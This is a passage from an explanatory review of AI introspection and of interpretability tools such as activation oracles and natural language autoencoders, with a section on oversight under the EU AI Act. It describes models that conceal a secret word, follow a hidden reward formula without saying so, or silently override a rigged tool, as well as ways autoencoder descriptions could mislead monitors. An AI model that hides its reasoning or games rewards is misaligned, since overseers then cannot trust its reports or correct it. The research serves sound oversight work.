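Atkinson and colleagues looked for this difference inside the network. They repeated the experiment with the open Qwen3 models, using adapters, small trainable additions to a network whose original parameters stay fixed.

In the largest model, with 32 billion parameters, the reports became accurate long after the choices matched the instilled preferences. At an early checkpoint, the model's choices correlated with those preferences at 0.82, but its reports correlated with its choices at only 0.25. At a later checkpoint, the figures were 0.92 and 0.83, although the training included no reports. So a model can act consistently on a preference without being able to report it accurately.

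This delay does not always occur. Google's Gemma 4 31B either improved at both tasks together or never learned to report well. The smaller Qwen models eventually chose about as well as the largest one but never reported accurately, and the reports of two of them became negatively correlated with their choices, which Atkinson and colleagues cannot fully explain. The early slump also disappeared in a single run in which the 32-billion-parameter model could reason before answering. Perhaps it generated a few hypothetical choices and inferred its preferences from them, which would be a different way of producing an accurate report.

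Atkinson and colleagues suspect that accurate reporting depends on where the network stores a preference. A preference stored in a late layer may arrive too late for the parts that put information into words. When the researchers disabled the adapter's layers in sequence, the accurate reporter responded five to six layers earlier than the inaccurate one. Qwen3-14B, which has 40 layers, reported badly after ordinary training but much better when they let training alter only the first 10, 15 or 20 layers. Restricting training to later layers did not help.

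They then tested directly whether choosing and reporting share components. They trained 32 pairs of small adapters, with one adapter in each pair on the early checkpoint and the other on the later one. Both learned the same new character from the same choices. All 64 adapters chose well, but the correlation between reports and choices was above 0.9 for every adapter on the later checkpoint and below 0.3 for every adapter on the early one.

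For each adapter, the software used integrated gradients to score how much every component contributed to the choices, and then how much it contributed to the reported numbers. If a and b are the two lists of scores, their cosine similarity is

cos(a, b) = Σ_j a_j b_j / ( √(Σ_j a_j²) × √(Σ_j b_j²) ).

The similarity score is 1 if the same components matter in the same proportions for choosing and for reporting, and close to 0 if the components' contributions to the two tasks are unrelated. The average was 0.34 for the accurate reporters and 0.08 for the inaccurate ones, a difference of 0.26 (95% confidence interval 0.16 to 0.36). Among the accurate reporters, components in layer 38 contributed most to both tasks. Among the inaccurate ones, layer 38 contributed most to reports, but layer 49 contributed most to choices.

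Attribution scores only estimate causal effects, so the researchers also tested the components directly. They switched on only the components that scored highest for one task and measured how much of the adapter's effect on the other task this restored. The accurate reporters needed 8 to 12 times fewer components to restore the same share of the effect.

Unlike in the refund example, researchers use attribution here to test whether the self-report relies on the same network components as the choice. The scores apply only to those components, so researchers must learn from the self-report that Gregor Samsa, another of the characters, cares more about a washing machine's noise than its price. They could run the test even on a report in a language they could not read.

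The test cannot yet answer this question for an individual model. The accurate reporters' scores had a standard deviation of 0.26, as large as the gap between the groups, so many models in the two groups cannot be told apart by their scores. Every accurate reporter was built on the later checkpoint and every inaccurate one on the early checkpoint, so some other difference between the checkpoints may have contributed to the gap. Atkinson and colleagues also compared 100 characters within the early checkpoint alone, which avoids this problem, but the correlation between component similarity and accuracy was only 0.20, with a confidence interval that barely excluded zero.

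Some of the models that reported accurately had low similarity scores. Atkinson and colleagues suggest that such a model might be a "correct confabulator", whose reports are true but come from a mechanism separate from the process they describe.

### Does a model explain itself better than an outsider can?

If a model has privileged access to its own workings, it should be able to explain itself better than another model with the same training can explain it. Li and colleagues tested this by training Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B to explain unchanged copies of themselves and of each other.

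One task was to predict the effect of removing part of the input. The copy answered a multiple-choice question that ended with a hint such as "Hint: A". The explainer received the question and the hint, and had to predict whether removing the hint would change the copy's answer and, if so, to what. Li and colleagues chose the questions so that the answer changed in about half the cases.

The other task concerned activation patching, which replaces some of a model's activations with those from a run on a different text. For example, while the copy processes "Paris is the capital of", the researchers insert activations from "Rome is the capital of". The explainer must predict whether the output will change, perhaps from France to Italy. The table shows how often the explainers got the whole prediction right.

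| Model to be explained | Explainer | Removing the hint | Patching activations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-8B, trained | 83.4% | 64.0% |
| Qwen3-8B | Llama-3.1-8B, trained | 58.1% | 54.1% |
| Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-8B, untrained | 8.9% | 5.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Llama-3.1-8B, trained | 63.8% | 48.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen3-8B, trained | 56.7% | 41.7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Llama-3.1-8B, untrained | 8.1% | 3.2% |

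On both tasks, each model explained its own behavior better than the other model explained it. Without training, Qwen predicted that removing the hint would change the answer only 8.6% of the time, so it had to learn this ability.

However, to predict what it would have answered without the hint, a model can simply ignore the hint, answer the question and report the result. The trained Qwen can do this because it knows roughly the same facts as the original and makes many of the same mistakes, whereas Llama makes different ones. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel, 2026) describes an earlier experiment with the same problem. Binder and colleagues found that models predicted their own behaviour better than other models could, but acknowledged that a model could succeed by simulating its response. Such a prediction is useful and depends on information that the outsider lacks,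 but it doesn't require knowing how the hint affected the original answer.

The patching results fit this explanation fairly well. When Li and colleagues trained Qwen on the text alone, without the replacement activations, its score fell only from 64.0% to 59.9%, still higher than the 54.1% that Llama reached with the activations. Most of Qwen's advantage on this task therefore seems to come from sharing the original's knowledge.

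A closely related model can share this advantage. In a third task, models learned to describe the kinds of text that activate particular patterns inside Llama-3.1-8B. Llama-3.1-8B itself scored 76.2 out of 100, about the same as its predecessor, Llama-3-8B, which scored 77.0, while Qwen scored 70.3. Li and colleagues found that explainers generally did better the more their activations resembled those of the model they were explaining. Singh and colleagues attribute this to the architecture, since a model already works with its own kind of activations and any other model first has to learn to translate them.

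Song and colleagues (2025) set a stricter standard, requiring a self-report to be more reliable than any method an outsider could use with the same amount of compute. The self-reports in the hint experiment do not meet this standard, because an engineer who can run the original Qwen can delete the hint and read the new answer. This takes no more compute than asking for an explanation, and the result is right by definition.

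### Answers that are already in the input

Singh and colleagues set two conditions for introspection. The model must have privileged access, and its report must come from a representation of its own internal state, not just from a computation that the state influences. For example, a simple rule that prints "my activations were altered" whenever the activations exceed some threshold might be very reliable, but few people would call it introspection.

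Two earlier experiments appear to fail even the first condition. In one, by Ji-An and colleagues, a model reads short descriptions of actions, some of them unethical, and the researchers sort the descriptions into two groups according to the model's activations. The model then sees examples from both groups and has to assign new descriptions to the right one. It could succeed by noticing that one group contains the unethical actions, without reading its own activations.

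To separate the two explanations, Singh and colleagues shuffled the ethical labels used to define the groups. The groups still depended on the activations but no longer corresponded to anything obvious in the text. Accuracy fell almost to the level a model would reach by always naming the larger group. In another version, a simple classifier given only the word embeddings matched or beat the model.

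The second experiment, by Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues, concerned conflicts between facts a model has learned and statements in a text, such as "Rome is the capital of France". The model had to predict which of three groups its own internal state belonged to. On one version of this task, Gemma 3 27B was right 48% of the time, compared with 57% for a classifier given only two names, such as "France" and "Rome".

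This objection does not apply to the preferences that Plunkett and colleagues instilled in their models. The original models could not guess the random weights from the same prompts, so the answer was not in the input. Singh and colleagues call this the most carefully controlled positive result of its kind. The objection does apply to the models' native preferences, which a model could largely guess from the task description. It also partly applies to CREDIT, the method that trained models to name influential information, because a classifier could often predict the influence from the question and the suggested answer.

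Singh and colleagues' second condition is harder to meet, and they do not think any current result meets it. They also point out that Plunkett and colleagues measured stable preferences, not the computation behind a single decision.

### Noticing an injected concept

In experiments with Claude models, Lindsey added a pattern that represents a concept, such as "bread", to the model's activations while it processed a prompt. The prompt explained that a researcher could inject "thoughts" into the model's mind and that some trials would be controls. Some models reported an injection in a fair share of the trials that had one, but rarely in the controls. The text didn't indicate which trials had an injection, so the reports must have depended on the activations.

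Singh and colleagues accept this but question what the models detected. Every injection also made the model's internal state unusual, so the model may have noticed only that something was odd. They therefore added a condition with no injection, in which the prompt told the model that it was obsessed with a concept and that everything it wanted to say related to the concept. They used open models because researchers outside Anthropic can't access the internals of the Claude models in Lindsey's study.

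Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen3-32B reproduced Lindsey's pattern when their only choices were "injection" and "no injection". But they also reported injections when the prompt alone had pushed them towards a concept. When Singh and colleagues added a third answer for manipulation through the prompt, Llama performed near chance, and Qwen mostly answered that nothing had happened. Claude might do better, and Singh and colleagues expect that training could teach models to distinguish injection from manipulation through the prompt.

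*A mechanistic study of language model introspection* partly answers this question. The researchers injected a concept at one of ten marked positions in a fixed text, or nowhere, and asked the model to name the position or answer "none". Three small open models named the right position 44% to 66% of the time on average, compared with 10% for guessing among the ten. Random patterns of the same strength did not have this effect, so the models were not simply reacting to the size of the disturbance.

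The researchers also traced the answer to particular attention heads, the separate units of the attention mechanism. One group of heads affected whether the model reported any change at all. One or two heads in a later layer helped select the position. When the researchers redirected these heads to a different position, the model usually named that one instead. This is good evidence that the reports came from the altered activations.

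The accuracy figures somewhat overstate the models' ability, because the researchers kept only the 300 concepts that had been easiest to locate in earlier trials. False alarms were also common in some versions of the task. When the digits were shuffled, the Llama model correctly answered "none" in only 13% of trials without an injection.

The dispute is partly about definitions. The mechanistic study counts detecting an internal anomaly as introspection if the anomaly causes the report in the right way, but Singh and colleagues do not. More important for the shop's manager, the experiments tested whether a model can notice a planted disturbance, not whether it can explain a decision. Singh and colleagues cite work by Lederman and Mahowald, who found that models could detect that a concept had been injected but could not reliably name it, and often gave common words instead. An agent that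 could report only that something had influenced it would be of little help with the refund.

### Questions that change the answer

A report may also be inaccurate because the question changed the state being reported. In *Don't Ask*, Martorell and Bianchi (2026) studied models' numerical ratings of four of their own states, such as how happy or focused they are. They take no position on whether models have feelings. For each state, they compared responses that a model wrote in two opposite moods to train a probe, a simple formula that estimates the state from the model's activations. They then had eight open models hold 100 conversations each and, after every response, asked for a rating from 0 to 9 in a side branch of the conversation.

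The rating question moved the probe's reading by a median of 3.1 standard deviations, compared with the same point in the conversation when the user continued without asking it. A neutral question about the length of the last response moved the reading just as far, so the disturbance is not specific to questions about feelings. The typical correlation between readings from consecutive responses was 0.50 when no question came between them and 0.12 after the rating question.

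The ratings were only weakly related to the model's state before the question. Even in the cases with a clear positive relationship, the probe's reading before the question explained an average of only 2.0% of the variation in the ratings, while its reading after the question explained 13.6%. The second figure may be too high, because the researchers took that reading just before the model produced its rating, so the probe may have partly picked up the rating itself.

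When Martorell and Bianchi pushed the activations towards or away from a state, the average rating of that state moved in the expected direction, by 0.9 to 2.1 points depending on the state. But a rating was more closely related to its own state's probe than to any other state's in only 9 of 32 combinations of model and state. Larger models did no better, although the largest had only 27 billion parameters, probably far fewer than the leading commercial systems have.

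These findings count against ratings of passing states, such as how confident an agent was when it issued a refund. A transformer can attend to activations from before the question, so the earlier state is not necessarily lost, but Martorell and Bianchi found no strong evidence that their models used it. The findings do not apply to the preference experiments, because a learned preference is stored in the model's parameters, which a question does not change.

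The manager can take this into account when phrasing a question. "How strongly did you feel the pull of that note, from 0 to 9?" is about a passing state, while "How much do notes about ratings usually affect your refunds?" is about a standing tendency, which is closer to what the models of Plunkett and colleagues reported with some success. An answer to the second question would explain yesterday's refund only if the agent had followed its usual tendency that day, and the engineer would have to rerun the case to find out.

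## Can reading a system's internal activations confirm its self-report?

Reruns can confirm that the note led to the refund, but they may not show whether the agent was pursuing high ratings or copying past actions. Any difference between the two lies in the agent's internal computation, so researchers have tried to check models' self-reports by examining that computation.

### Two ways to add 36 and 59

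Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, asked Claude 3.5 Haiku, a lightweight commercial model from 2024, for the sum of 36 and 59. It answered 95. When they asked how it got that answer, it said it added 6 and 9 to get 15, carried the 1, then added 3, 5 and 1, which is the method taught in schools.

The model had run two calculations in parallel. One estimated the size of the answer, adding a number near 36 to a number near 60 to get a sum near 92. The other found only the last digit, using a memorized rule that a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 gives a number ending in 5. The model combined the two results to get 95, the number close to 92 that ends in 5. Its account matches this procedure only in using the memorized sum of 6 and 9, since the carried 1 played no part in the calculation the researchers traced.

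Checking the model's answers wouldn't expose the mismatch, since both methods lead to 95. Input scores wouldn't help either, because both numbers matter in both methods. Lindsey and colleagues suggest that the model learned to explain addition by imitating explanations in its training data, while training directly shaped how it adds, so the two didn't have to agree.

To trace the calculation, the researchers built a substitute for the model by replacing part of the network with 30 million simpler units, many of them tied to a recognizable concept. They then computed how much each unit contributed to the others and to the answer. This is attribution applied inside the network, but it describes the substitute, so they tested the results on the original model. For example, the model completes "the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin", and the trace contained units for Texas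 between Dallas and Austin. When the researchers replaced the Texas pattern in the original model with one for California, it answered "Sacramento". They tested the addition rule similarly, on a journal citation whose year the model had to supply. Replacing the pattern for 6 plus 9 with the one for 9 plus 9 changed the year from 1995 to 1998.

Such a test is strong evidence because it can refute an explanation. But Lindsey and colleagues got satisfying insight from their traces for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Each trace also takes a lot of expert work, so a shop could not run this test for every disputed refund.

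### Asking questions about activations

Activation oracles are a cheaper tool. An oracle is a language model that receives another model's activations as part of its prompt and answers questions about them in ordinary language. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, put placeholder tokens in the oracle's prompt. At each placeholder, the software adds an activation v from the model under study to the oracle's own activation h, after scaling v to the same length:

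h′ = h + ‖h‖ × v / ‖v‖.

They trained oracles on about a million examples of three kinds. Some asked about hidden instructions given to the model, such as what tone it had to adopt. Others were yes-or-no questions about a text, such as whether a film review was positive. In the rest, the oracle had to reproduce up to 20 tokens that came before or after the activations. In each case, training raises the probability of the known answer,

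log p(answer | question, activations).

The three training tasks reward an oracle for recovering facts about the text that produced the activations. None of them requires it to identify what caused a decision, so an engineer who asks an oracle why the agent issued a refund is relying on it to generalize well beyond its training.

Oracles do generalize to some extent. Karvonen and colleagues tested them on models that other researchers had trained to give hints about a secret word without writing it. The oracle named the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier method that looks inside the model. The word appeared nowhere in the input, so the oracle must have drawn on the activations. Karvonen and colleagues acknowledge that their oracles often guess incorrectly, were not trained to express uncertainty, and do not show the mechanism behind an answer.

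The question can also cause the oracle to give a wrong answer. When researchers at Anthropic trained their own oracles, simple rewordings of the question shifted the scores by about ten percentage points. When asked about a response to a query on bypassing electronic locks, one oracle produced an unrelated, made-up story about memorable brand names. If the engineer asks whether the agent wanted a high rating, the question suggests an answer.

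### Descriptions that can rebuild an activation

The same Anthropic researchers developed a tool that needs no questions. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, start with two copies of the model they want to study. The first, the verbalizer, reads one activation h and writes a short description z. The second, the reconstructor (AR), reads only the description and tries to reproduce the activation. Training minimizes the average squared distance

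L = E ‖h − AR(z)‖².

The verbalizer's reward therefore rises as the rebuilt activation gets closer to the original. The researchers measure success by the fraction of variance explained, which is 0 if the reconstructor always returns the average activation and 1 if it rebuilds every activation perfectly. Their autoencoders for three Claude models reached 0.6 to 0.8.

This objective doesn't require the description to be true, or even readable. To get readable English, the researchers first trained both copies on summaries by Claude Opus 4.5, which had read the text before each activation and guessed what a language model would be attending to at that point. The verbalizer's descriptions therefore begin as imitations of these guesses. During the main training, the researchers also penalized the verbalizer for moving too far from the style of the summaries.

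Even so, these descriptions have led to discoveries. In one test, a user asked Claude Opus 4.6 to solve an arithmetic problem with a code tool. The correct answer was 491, but the researchers had rigged the tool to return 492. The model answered 491 and did not mention the discrepancy. The descriptions suggested that it had worked out 491 before calling the tool and then relied on its own result. A trace like the one for addition supported this by showing that a pattern for numbers ending in 91 was already active while the model read the problem. An overseer who saw only the answer would have assumed that it came from the tool.

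In another case, an early version of the model replied in Russian to an English message that mentioned vodka. The word "vodka" did not seem to be the cause, because the descriptions referred to Russian before it appeared, and the model still replied in Russian when the researchers changed it to "champagne". They eventually found faulty training examples in which someone had translated the prompts into English but left the replies in the original language.

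### Identifying a state without explaining it

The descriptions also contain many false statements. Given a text about Korean historical records, the verbalizer named a chronicle that the text did not mention. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that claims about general themes were right more often than specific details, and that claims that recurred at neighbouring tokens were more reliable. The rate of false claims stayed roughly the same throughout training. But Chen (2026), in *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, found that in Qwen, Gemma and Apertus models, training added more unsupported details as it made the descriptions more useful for predicting a model's behaviour. Chen's alternative objective, which models the whole range of activations that could fit a description, limited this increase.

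When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues deleted individual claims, the reconstructor rebuilt the activation less accurately on average after losing a true claim than after losing a false one. This fits the idea that a wrong detail should make the activation harder to rebuild, but the results were too noisy to judge single claims. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) describes a related audit that reverses one claim at a time. In one case, the reconstruction depended on the wording of a claim even though the claim was false.

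The manager needs to know what the model was doing, but statements about that are harder to check than statements about the input, which readers can compare with the transcript. Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, argue that reconstruction does not test statements about what the model was doing. They imagine a description that links an activation to apologetic words such as "sorry" and adds that the model is choosing to break bad news gently. The link may be enough to locate the activation, so the claim about the model's choice could be false without affecting the reconstruction score.

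Suppose one description in the refund case reads "a note about highly rated refunds; the agent is pursuing a high rating" and another reads "a note about highly rated refunds; the agent is repeating a past action". If the reconstructor produces the same activation from both, both receive the same reward. Training compares each description with one activation and does not test whether the description rules out a competing explanation. The autoencoder may therefore fail to distinguish the two agents that the manager could not tell apart by rerunning them.

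Denamganaï (2026), in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, turns this worry into a proof. Let σ be a rule that consistently swaps phrases, such as "pursuing a rating" and "repeating a past action". If the verbalizer applies σ to everything it writes and the reconstructor first undoes the swap, then

AR(σ⁻¹(σ(z))) = AR(z).

Every reconstruction score stays the same, but a person reading the new descriptions would believe the opposite of what the old ones stated. So no reconstruction score can guarantee that readers will learn the truth. The proof doesn't show that trained autoencoders use such a code, and some evidence suggests that they mostly don't. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues paraphrased descriptions or translated them into French, reconstruction got only slightly worse.

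### Choosing between a true account and a false one

Denamganaï also measured how much the descriptions help a reader, using the publicly released autoencoders for Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-3-12B. For each of about 95 conversations, a language model wrote short true accounts and up to eight false versions of each account, with one or two claims altered. One false version changed a reality-shifting adventure into a time-travelling one. Another language model, the judge, read the autoencoder's description and picked the account that the description supported.

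The score is the share of false versions that rank below the true account, so guessing gives 0.5. Some false versions are easy to spot without any evidence, so Denamganaï also gave the judge a description from a different conversation and used that score as a floor. For Qwen, the correct description raised the score from 0.563 to 0.615, which closes

(0.615 − 0.563) / (1 − 0.563) ≈ 12%

of the gap to a perfect score. For Gemma, the figure was 26%. A judge that read the transcript closed almost the entire gap, although this comparison is somewhat unfair, because Denamganaï had kept only false versions that a model reading the transcript rejected.

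The judge did much better with the descriptions on an easier task, where the alternatives were true accounts of other conversations. It scored 0.857 with Qwen's descriptions. The descriptions contained enough information to identify the conversation, but usually too little to decide which of two similar accounts of it was true.

A second experiment is more relevant to self-reports, because an overseer who has the transcript does not need a description of it. In this experiment, the judge had to decide whether a hint had caused the model's answer to a multiple-choice question. Qwen answered B to one question without a hint, but switched to D when told that a professor favoured D. In the matching control, the professor favoured B, and Qwen kept its answer. Both transcripts contain a hint followed by the answer it suggests, so only the run without a hint shows which answer the hint caused.

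The activations contained information about the cause, since a probe applied to the activation just before the answer could partly distinguish the two situations. Given one case of each kind, it ranked them correctly 72% to 73% of the time for Qwen and 76% to 87% for Gemma, depending on the question set. But none of the 465 descriptions for Qwen or the 630 for Gemma mentioned the hint. They covered the question, its topic and the fact that an answer was due. No method of reading the descriptions closed more than 8% of the gap.

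An activation oracle for Gemma did no better on the hints, but this was a weak test of oracles. Denamganaï gave the oracle only the instruction "Describe this text." and used activations from a layer it was not trained on. Asking directly about the hint might have worked better, but it could also have suggested the answer. The autoencoder result also covers only two fairly small models, at one layer and one token position in each.

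If the refund agent's description did not mention the note, the manager could not conclude that the note had no influence. A description that did mention it would prove little more, because the agent had just read the note.

### What the developers recommend

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had already acknowledged many of these problems. They advise people to read the descriptions for recurring themes, treat them as hypotheses and confirm them by other methods, as they did with the rigged tool. Anthropic's public announcement, *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), is less cautious, with the subtitle "Turning Claude's thoughts into text". Šekrst and Geld worry that a regulator who takes this literally might treat a description as testimony, or its failure to mention something as proof of innocence.

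The developers also argue that a description has advantages over a follow-up question. The verbalizer sees only one activation, so it has less to guess from than a model that can reread the transcript. It is also rewarded for describing the activation fully, so it might reveal something that a deceptive model would hide. These arguments are reasonable, but the verbalizer starts as a copy of the model and has the same general knowledge. Denamganaï cites experiments in which such tools often reported their own knowledge instead of that of the model under study. If the agent and the verbalizer both attribute the decision to the note, they may be making the same guess.

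Later work by Mossing, one of the original developers, and Bazzani suggests that the tools can improve. *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (Bazzani and Mossing, 2026) introduces tests of whether descriptions reveal that a hint misled a model or that the model fabricated something without saying so. Extended autoencoders that draw on several layers and token positions do better on these tests and produce descriptions with fewer false claims. With long training, however, some results improved at first and then got worse.

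There is also evidence that the descriptions contain more than a summary of the input. In *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026) studied models trained to conceal a secret word, as in the oracle experiment. They subtracted the original model's activations from those of the retrained one and gave the difference to the verbalizer. Its descriptions included the secret word for most of the models. The most informative activations came from positions before the user's message, so they reflected what training had changed in the model rather than what drove a particular reply. This method might reveal a habit the refund agent acquired in training, but a note in the agent's memory changes its input, not its parameters.

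### Changing the state that a report describes

Oracles and autoencoders thus provide a second report, which needs checking like the first. This second report is most useful when it includes a possibility missing from the agent's own account, as with the rigged tool. To test that possibility, the engineer has to change something inside the agent and see whether its behaviour changes as predicted.

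An autoencoder can help with this step too. In another experiment by Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, the user asked for an odd number, but the model's instructions contained a formula that rewarded even ones. The model usually gave an even number and never mentioned the reward. The researchers edited the description of one activation so that even numbers led to a penalty, ran the original and edited descriptions through the reconstructor, and added the difference between the results to the model's activations. The model then gave odd numbers much more often. Šekrst and Geld accept that this shows a causal connection, but not that the model's internal state was a belief about rewards. The change might have worked like an extra line in the prompt.

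A framework called NeuroFaith instead starts from the self-report. It identifies the important concepts in a model's explanation, then intervenes on the model's internal representations to test whether those concepts influence the prediction. If a model explains that Dallas is in Texas and that the capital of Texas is Austin, the concept to test is Texas. If the refund agent cites the customer's goodwill, the engineer would suppress the agent's representation of goodwill and see whether refunds become less likely. Because the test measures the agent's behavior, an explanation can't pass just by being fluent.

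But the engineer first has to find that representation, and the network may hold the same information in several places. In *From Correlation to Cause*, Munigety (2026) found units in GPT-2, a small model from 2019, that responded strongly to particular names in a sentence. With 15 of them switched off at once, the model still chose the right name in 98% of test prompts. As with the note and the angry tone in Case A, removing one of several sufficient causes inside a network may change nothing. A goodwill test with no effect would therefore not prove the agent's explanation false.

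A positive result also has limits, since it may confirm only part of an account. Claude 3.5 Haiku's account of its addition would probably pass a test for the sum of 6 and 9, because the model does use that sum. Only a test for the carried 1 could expose the error, and the engineer would have to know what a carried 1 would look like in the activations of a model that may never compute one.

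## What must an explanation add for a human overseer to use it?

Suppose the engineer has rerun the agent and confirmed that the note about ratings led to the refund. The manager now knows what influenced the decision but still has to respond to it, and a list of attributions with the note at the top offers little guidance on how.

Mansi, Kim and Riedl (2026), in *Evaluating Actionability in Explainable AI*, interviewed nine doctors and five computer science teachers about what they would do with an AI system's explanations. The doctors imagined a system that recommends drug doses, and the teachers imagined one that places students in courses. Together they described 60 actions, based on 12 kinds of information. Some were actions away from the screen, such as phoning a pharmacist or talking to another teacher. But one doctor wanted to see the variables the model had used, struggled to name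 anything they would do with them, and finally answered, "I think I would trust the application more." A feature list could easily make the manager trust the agent more too, even if the refund was a mistake.

### Four decisions about one refund

An overseer may have to approve an agent's action, stop the agent, correct it, or establish who is responsible for what it did. Each of these tasks requires information that a feature list leaves out.

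The manager needs to know what the agent would otherwise have done before approving the refund. A refund for a late parcel may look harmless if the manager doesn't know that the customer only wanted a delivery date, which the agent could have sent. In *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence*, a 2019 review of research from philosophy, psychology and cognitive science, Tim Miller concluded that everyday explanations are contrastive, meaning that people ask why one thing happened instead of another. He also found that they are selective, because people pick one or two causes out of many and do not expect a complete account. A selective explanation saves the manager time, but whoever selects the causes also decides which ones the manager will overlook.

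To stop the agent, the manager needs a warning while the agent is still working. If it has issued eight unrequested refunds since nine o'clock, even an excellent explanation at the end of the day comes too late.

To correct the agent, an overseer needs to know what would have changed its action and what goal or rule connected the note to the refund. If the agent was copying past actions, deleting the note and others like it may be enough. If it was pursuing high ratings, it may find another way to earn them after the notes are gone, so the shop would do better to stop showing it the ratings.

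To assign responsibility, the manager needs to know where the influences on the decision came from. The agent wrote the note itself, an engineer chose to store ratings next to past actions, and nobody set a limit on refunds, but the manager cannot learn any of this from the note's score of 0.8. The manager also needs to know which rules were in force at the time and whether anyone approved the payment.

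For all four tasks, the manager should be able to check the explanation and know how uncertain it is. The table shows what the engineer could write about the refund instead of a list of scores. The figures are invented and follow Case B, in which a refund requires both the note and an angry message.

| What the manager needs | What the explanation contains |
|---|---|
| The rejected alternative | The agent refunded the order instead of sending a delivery date, which is what the customer had asked for. |
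| What would have changed the action | The agent issued a refund in 18 of 20 reruns with the original note and message. It did so in 2 of 20 with a harmless note, and in 2 of 20 with a polite message. |
| The rule | The shop refunds parcels that are more than 14 days late. This one was ten days late, and the agent never opened the policy. |
| The goal | When the engineer changed the note to record a low rating, refunds fell to 3 of 20. This suggests that the agent was pursuing ratings, not just copying. |
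| The uncertainty | The engineer tested one customer's case and did not examine the other notes in memory. |
| The evidence | The original note, the customer's message, the policy and the logs of all 80 reruns are attached. |

The Minimal Explanation Packet of Chaduvula and colleagues could hold all of this, but not all of it has to be ready at the same time. Before the payment, software could show the manager the customer's request, the proposed refund and the relevant line of the policy. These facts are in the shop's records, so the manager can turn down the refund without knowing what caused the agent's decision. The reruns take longer and matter mainly when the manager wants to prevent the next unwanted refund.

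### Arguments for an action and causes of an action

Philosophers also distinguish what explains an action from the reason for which someone acted. Othello's jealousy helps explain why he kills Desdemona, but his own reason is that he believes she has been unfaithful. Neither justifies the killing. Similarly, the note can explain the refund without being a good reason for it.

When an agent cites the shop's policy to justify a refund, the policy may support the refund even if it played no part in the agent's decision. The manager can look up the policy and approve the payment on that basis. To correct the agent, however, the manager needs to know whether the policy affected the decision. If the manager rewrites the policy to prevent such refunds, an agent that never consulted it will carry on as before.

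The opinion paper *From Plausible to Actionable* (Herrewijnen, Muscato et al., 2026) proposes treating self-reports as arguments in this sense. It describes self-reports as very plausible and questionably faithful, but potentially very actionable, meaning they can help people make informed decisions and act effectively. In its medical example, a model lists the clinical evidence for and against several diagnoses and leaves the choice to the doctor. The doctor can check whether the patient has a fever without knowing how the model works.

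They also argue that current tests of faithfulness are unsuitable for language models. They examine three assumptions that Jacovi and Goldberg had found behind such tests. The first is that two models make the same predictions only if they reason in the same way, but a language model can give different answers and explanations when it receives the same prompt twice. The second is that a model reasons similarly about similar inputs if it reaches similar decisions, but removing a comma can change a language model's answer. The third is that some parts of the input matter more than others and contribute independently. Tests based on this assumption delete the supposedly important parts, but a language model may answer as if nothing were missing, as ChatGPT did with the film reviews.

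These are good reasons to distrust a single deletion and rerun, but they are weaker objections to the tests this refund would need. The engineer can repeat each run 20 times, make harmless edits to see how much the agent's behaviour varies anyway, and replace the note with a normal one instead of leaving a gap. Herrewijnen and colleagues also question whether self-reports are faithful, arguing that language models have no access to the processes behind their outputs. The experiments in which redirecting particular attention heads changed a model's report are evidence against such a general claim, although they involved planted disturbances, not ordinary decisions.

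Herrewijnen and colleagues do not want usefulness to replace faithfulness, and they state that nobody can safely act on an unfaithful explanation. This seems to conflict with their view that self-reports of doubtful faithfulness can be highly actionable, but both can hold if the overseer's task determines which claims have to be true. For example, a manager relies on claims about the parcel and the policy when approving a refund, but on a claim about the agent when deleting a note.

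They also suggest having a language model translate attribution scores into plain language for people without technical training. They warn that the translation may omit or invent causes, and recommend verifying it. In Hong and Roth's experiment, a fluent rewrite removed most of the benefit of a quoted sentence, which is another reason to keep the original evidence next to the summary.

### What EU law requires

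The EU's AI Act has one provision for overseers and another for the people a decision affects. Article 14, the provision for overseers, requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. As *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) summarizes the Act, overseers should be able to monitor for anomalies, stay alert to the risk of over-relying on the system, interpret its outputs, override or reverse those outputs, and intervene. The Act does not prescribe a feature list or any other form of explanation for this purpose.

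Article 86 gives people a right to an explanation when an organization bases a decision about them on the output of a high-risk system from most of the categories in the Act's Annex III, such as employment and education. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. According to RGPD's unofficial reprint, *Article 86 Right to explanation of individual decision-making*, the person can then demand "clear and meaningful explanations of the role of the AI system" in the procedure, as well as the main elements of the decision. Attribution scores might help describe the system's role, but they would not cover the rules the organization applied or what its staff did with the output.

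The right applies only where EU law does not already provide the same one, according to Mishcon de Reya's *Article 86*, a law firm's reprint. EU data protection law provides a related right for automated decisions, which the EU Court of Justice interpreted in case C-203/22 in February 2025. A mobile phone company had refused an Austrian customer a contract costing ten euros a month because an automated credit check had rated her as a poor risk. The court ruled that she was entitled to an intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to her data. A complex formula or a detailed description of every step would not meet this requirement. The court suggested that it might be enough to tell her how far different personal data would have led to a different result.

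This suggestion is close to the second row of the refund table. It also supports using removal tests rather than Shapley values, because the customer cannot tell from a share of credit whether a higher income would have got her the contract.

Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus delays key deadlines, introduces new rules* reports that a regulation amending the AI Act entered into force on 27 July 2026. The obligations in the first three sections of Chapter III, which include Article 14, now apply to Annex III systems from 2 December 2027, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. They apply to AI systems built into products such as lifts or toys from 2 August 2028, according to SCL's *European Parliament and Council of the EU agree Digital Omnibus on AI*. But the European Commission's *Article 86* page places the right to an explanation in Chapter IX, outside those sections.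 Most of the original Act was due to apply from 2 August 2026, so a company should not assume that Article 86 was also delayed.

A shop's refunds are unlikely to fall under either article. An agent that rejects job applicants probably would.

### When people receive AI advice

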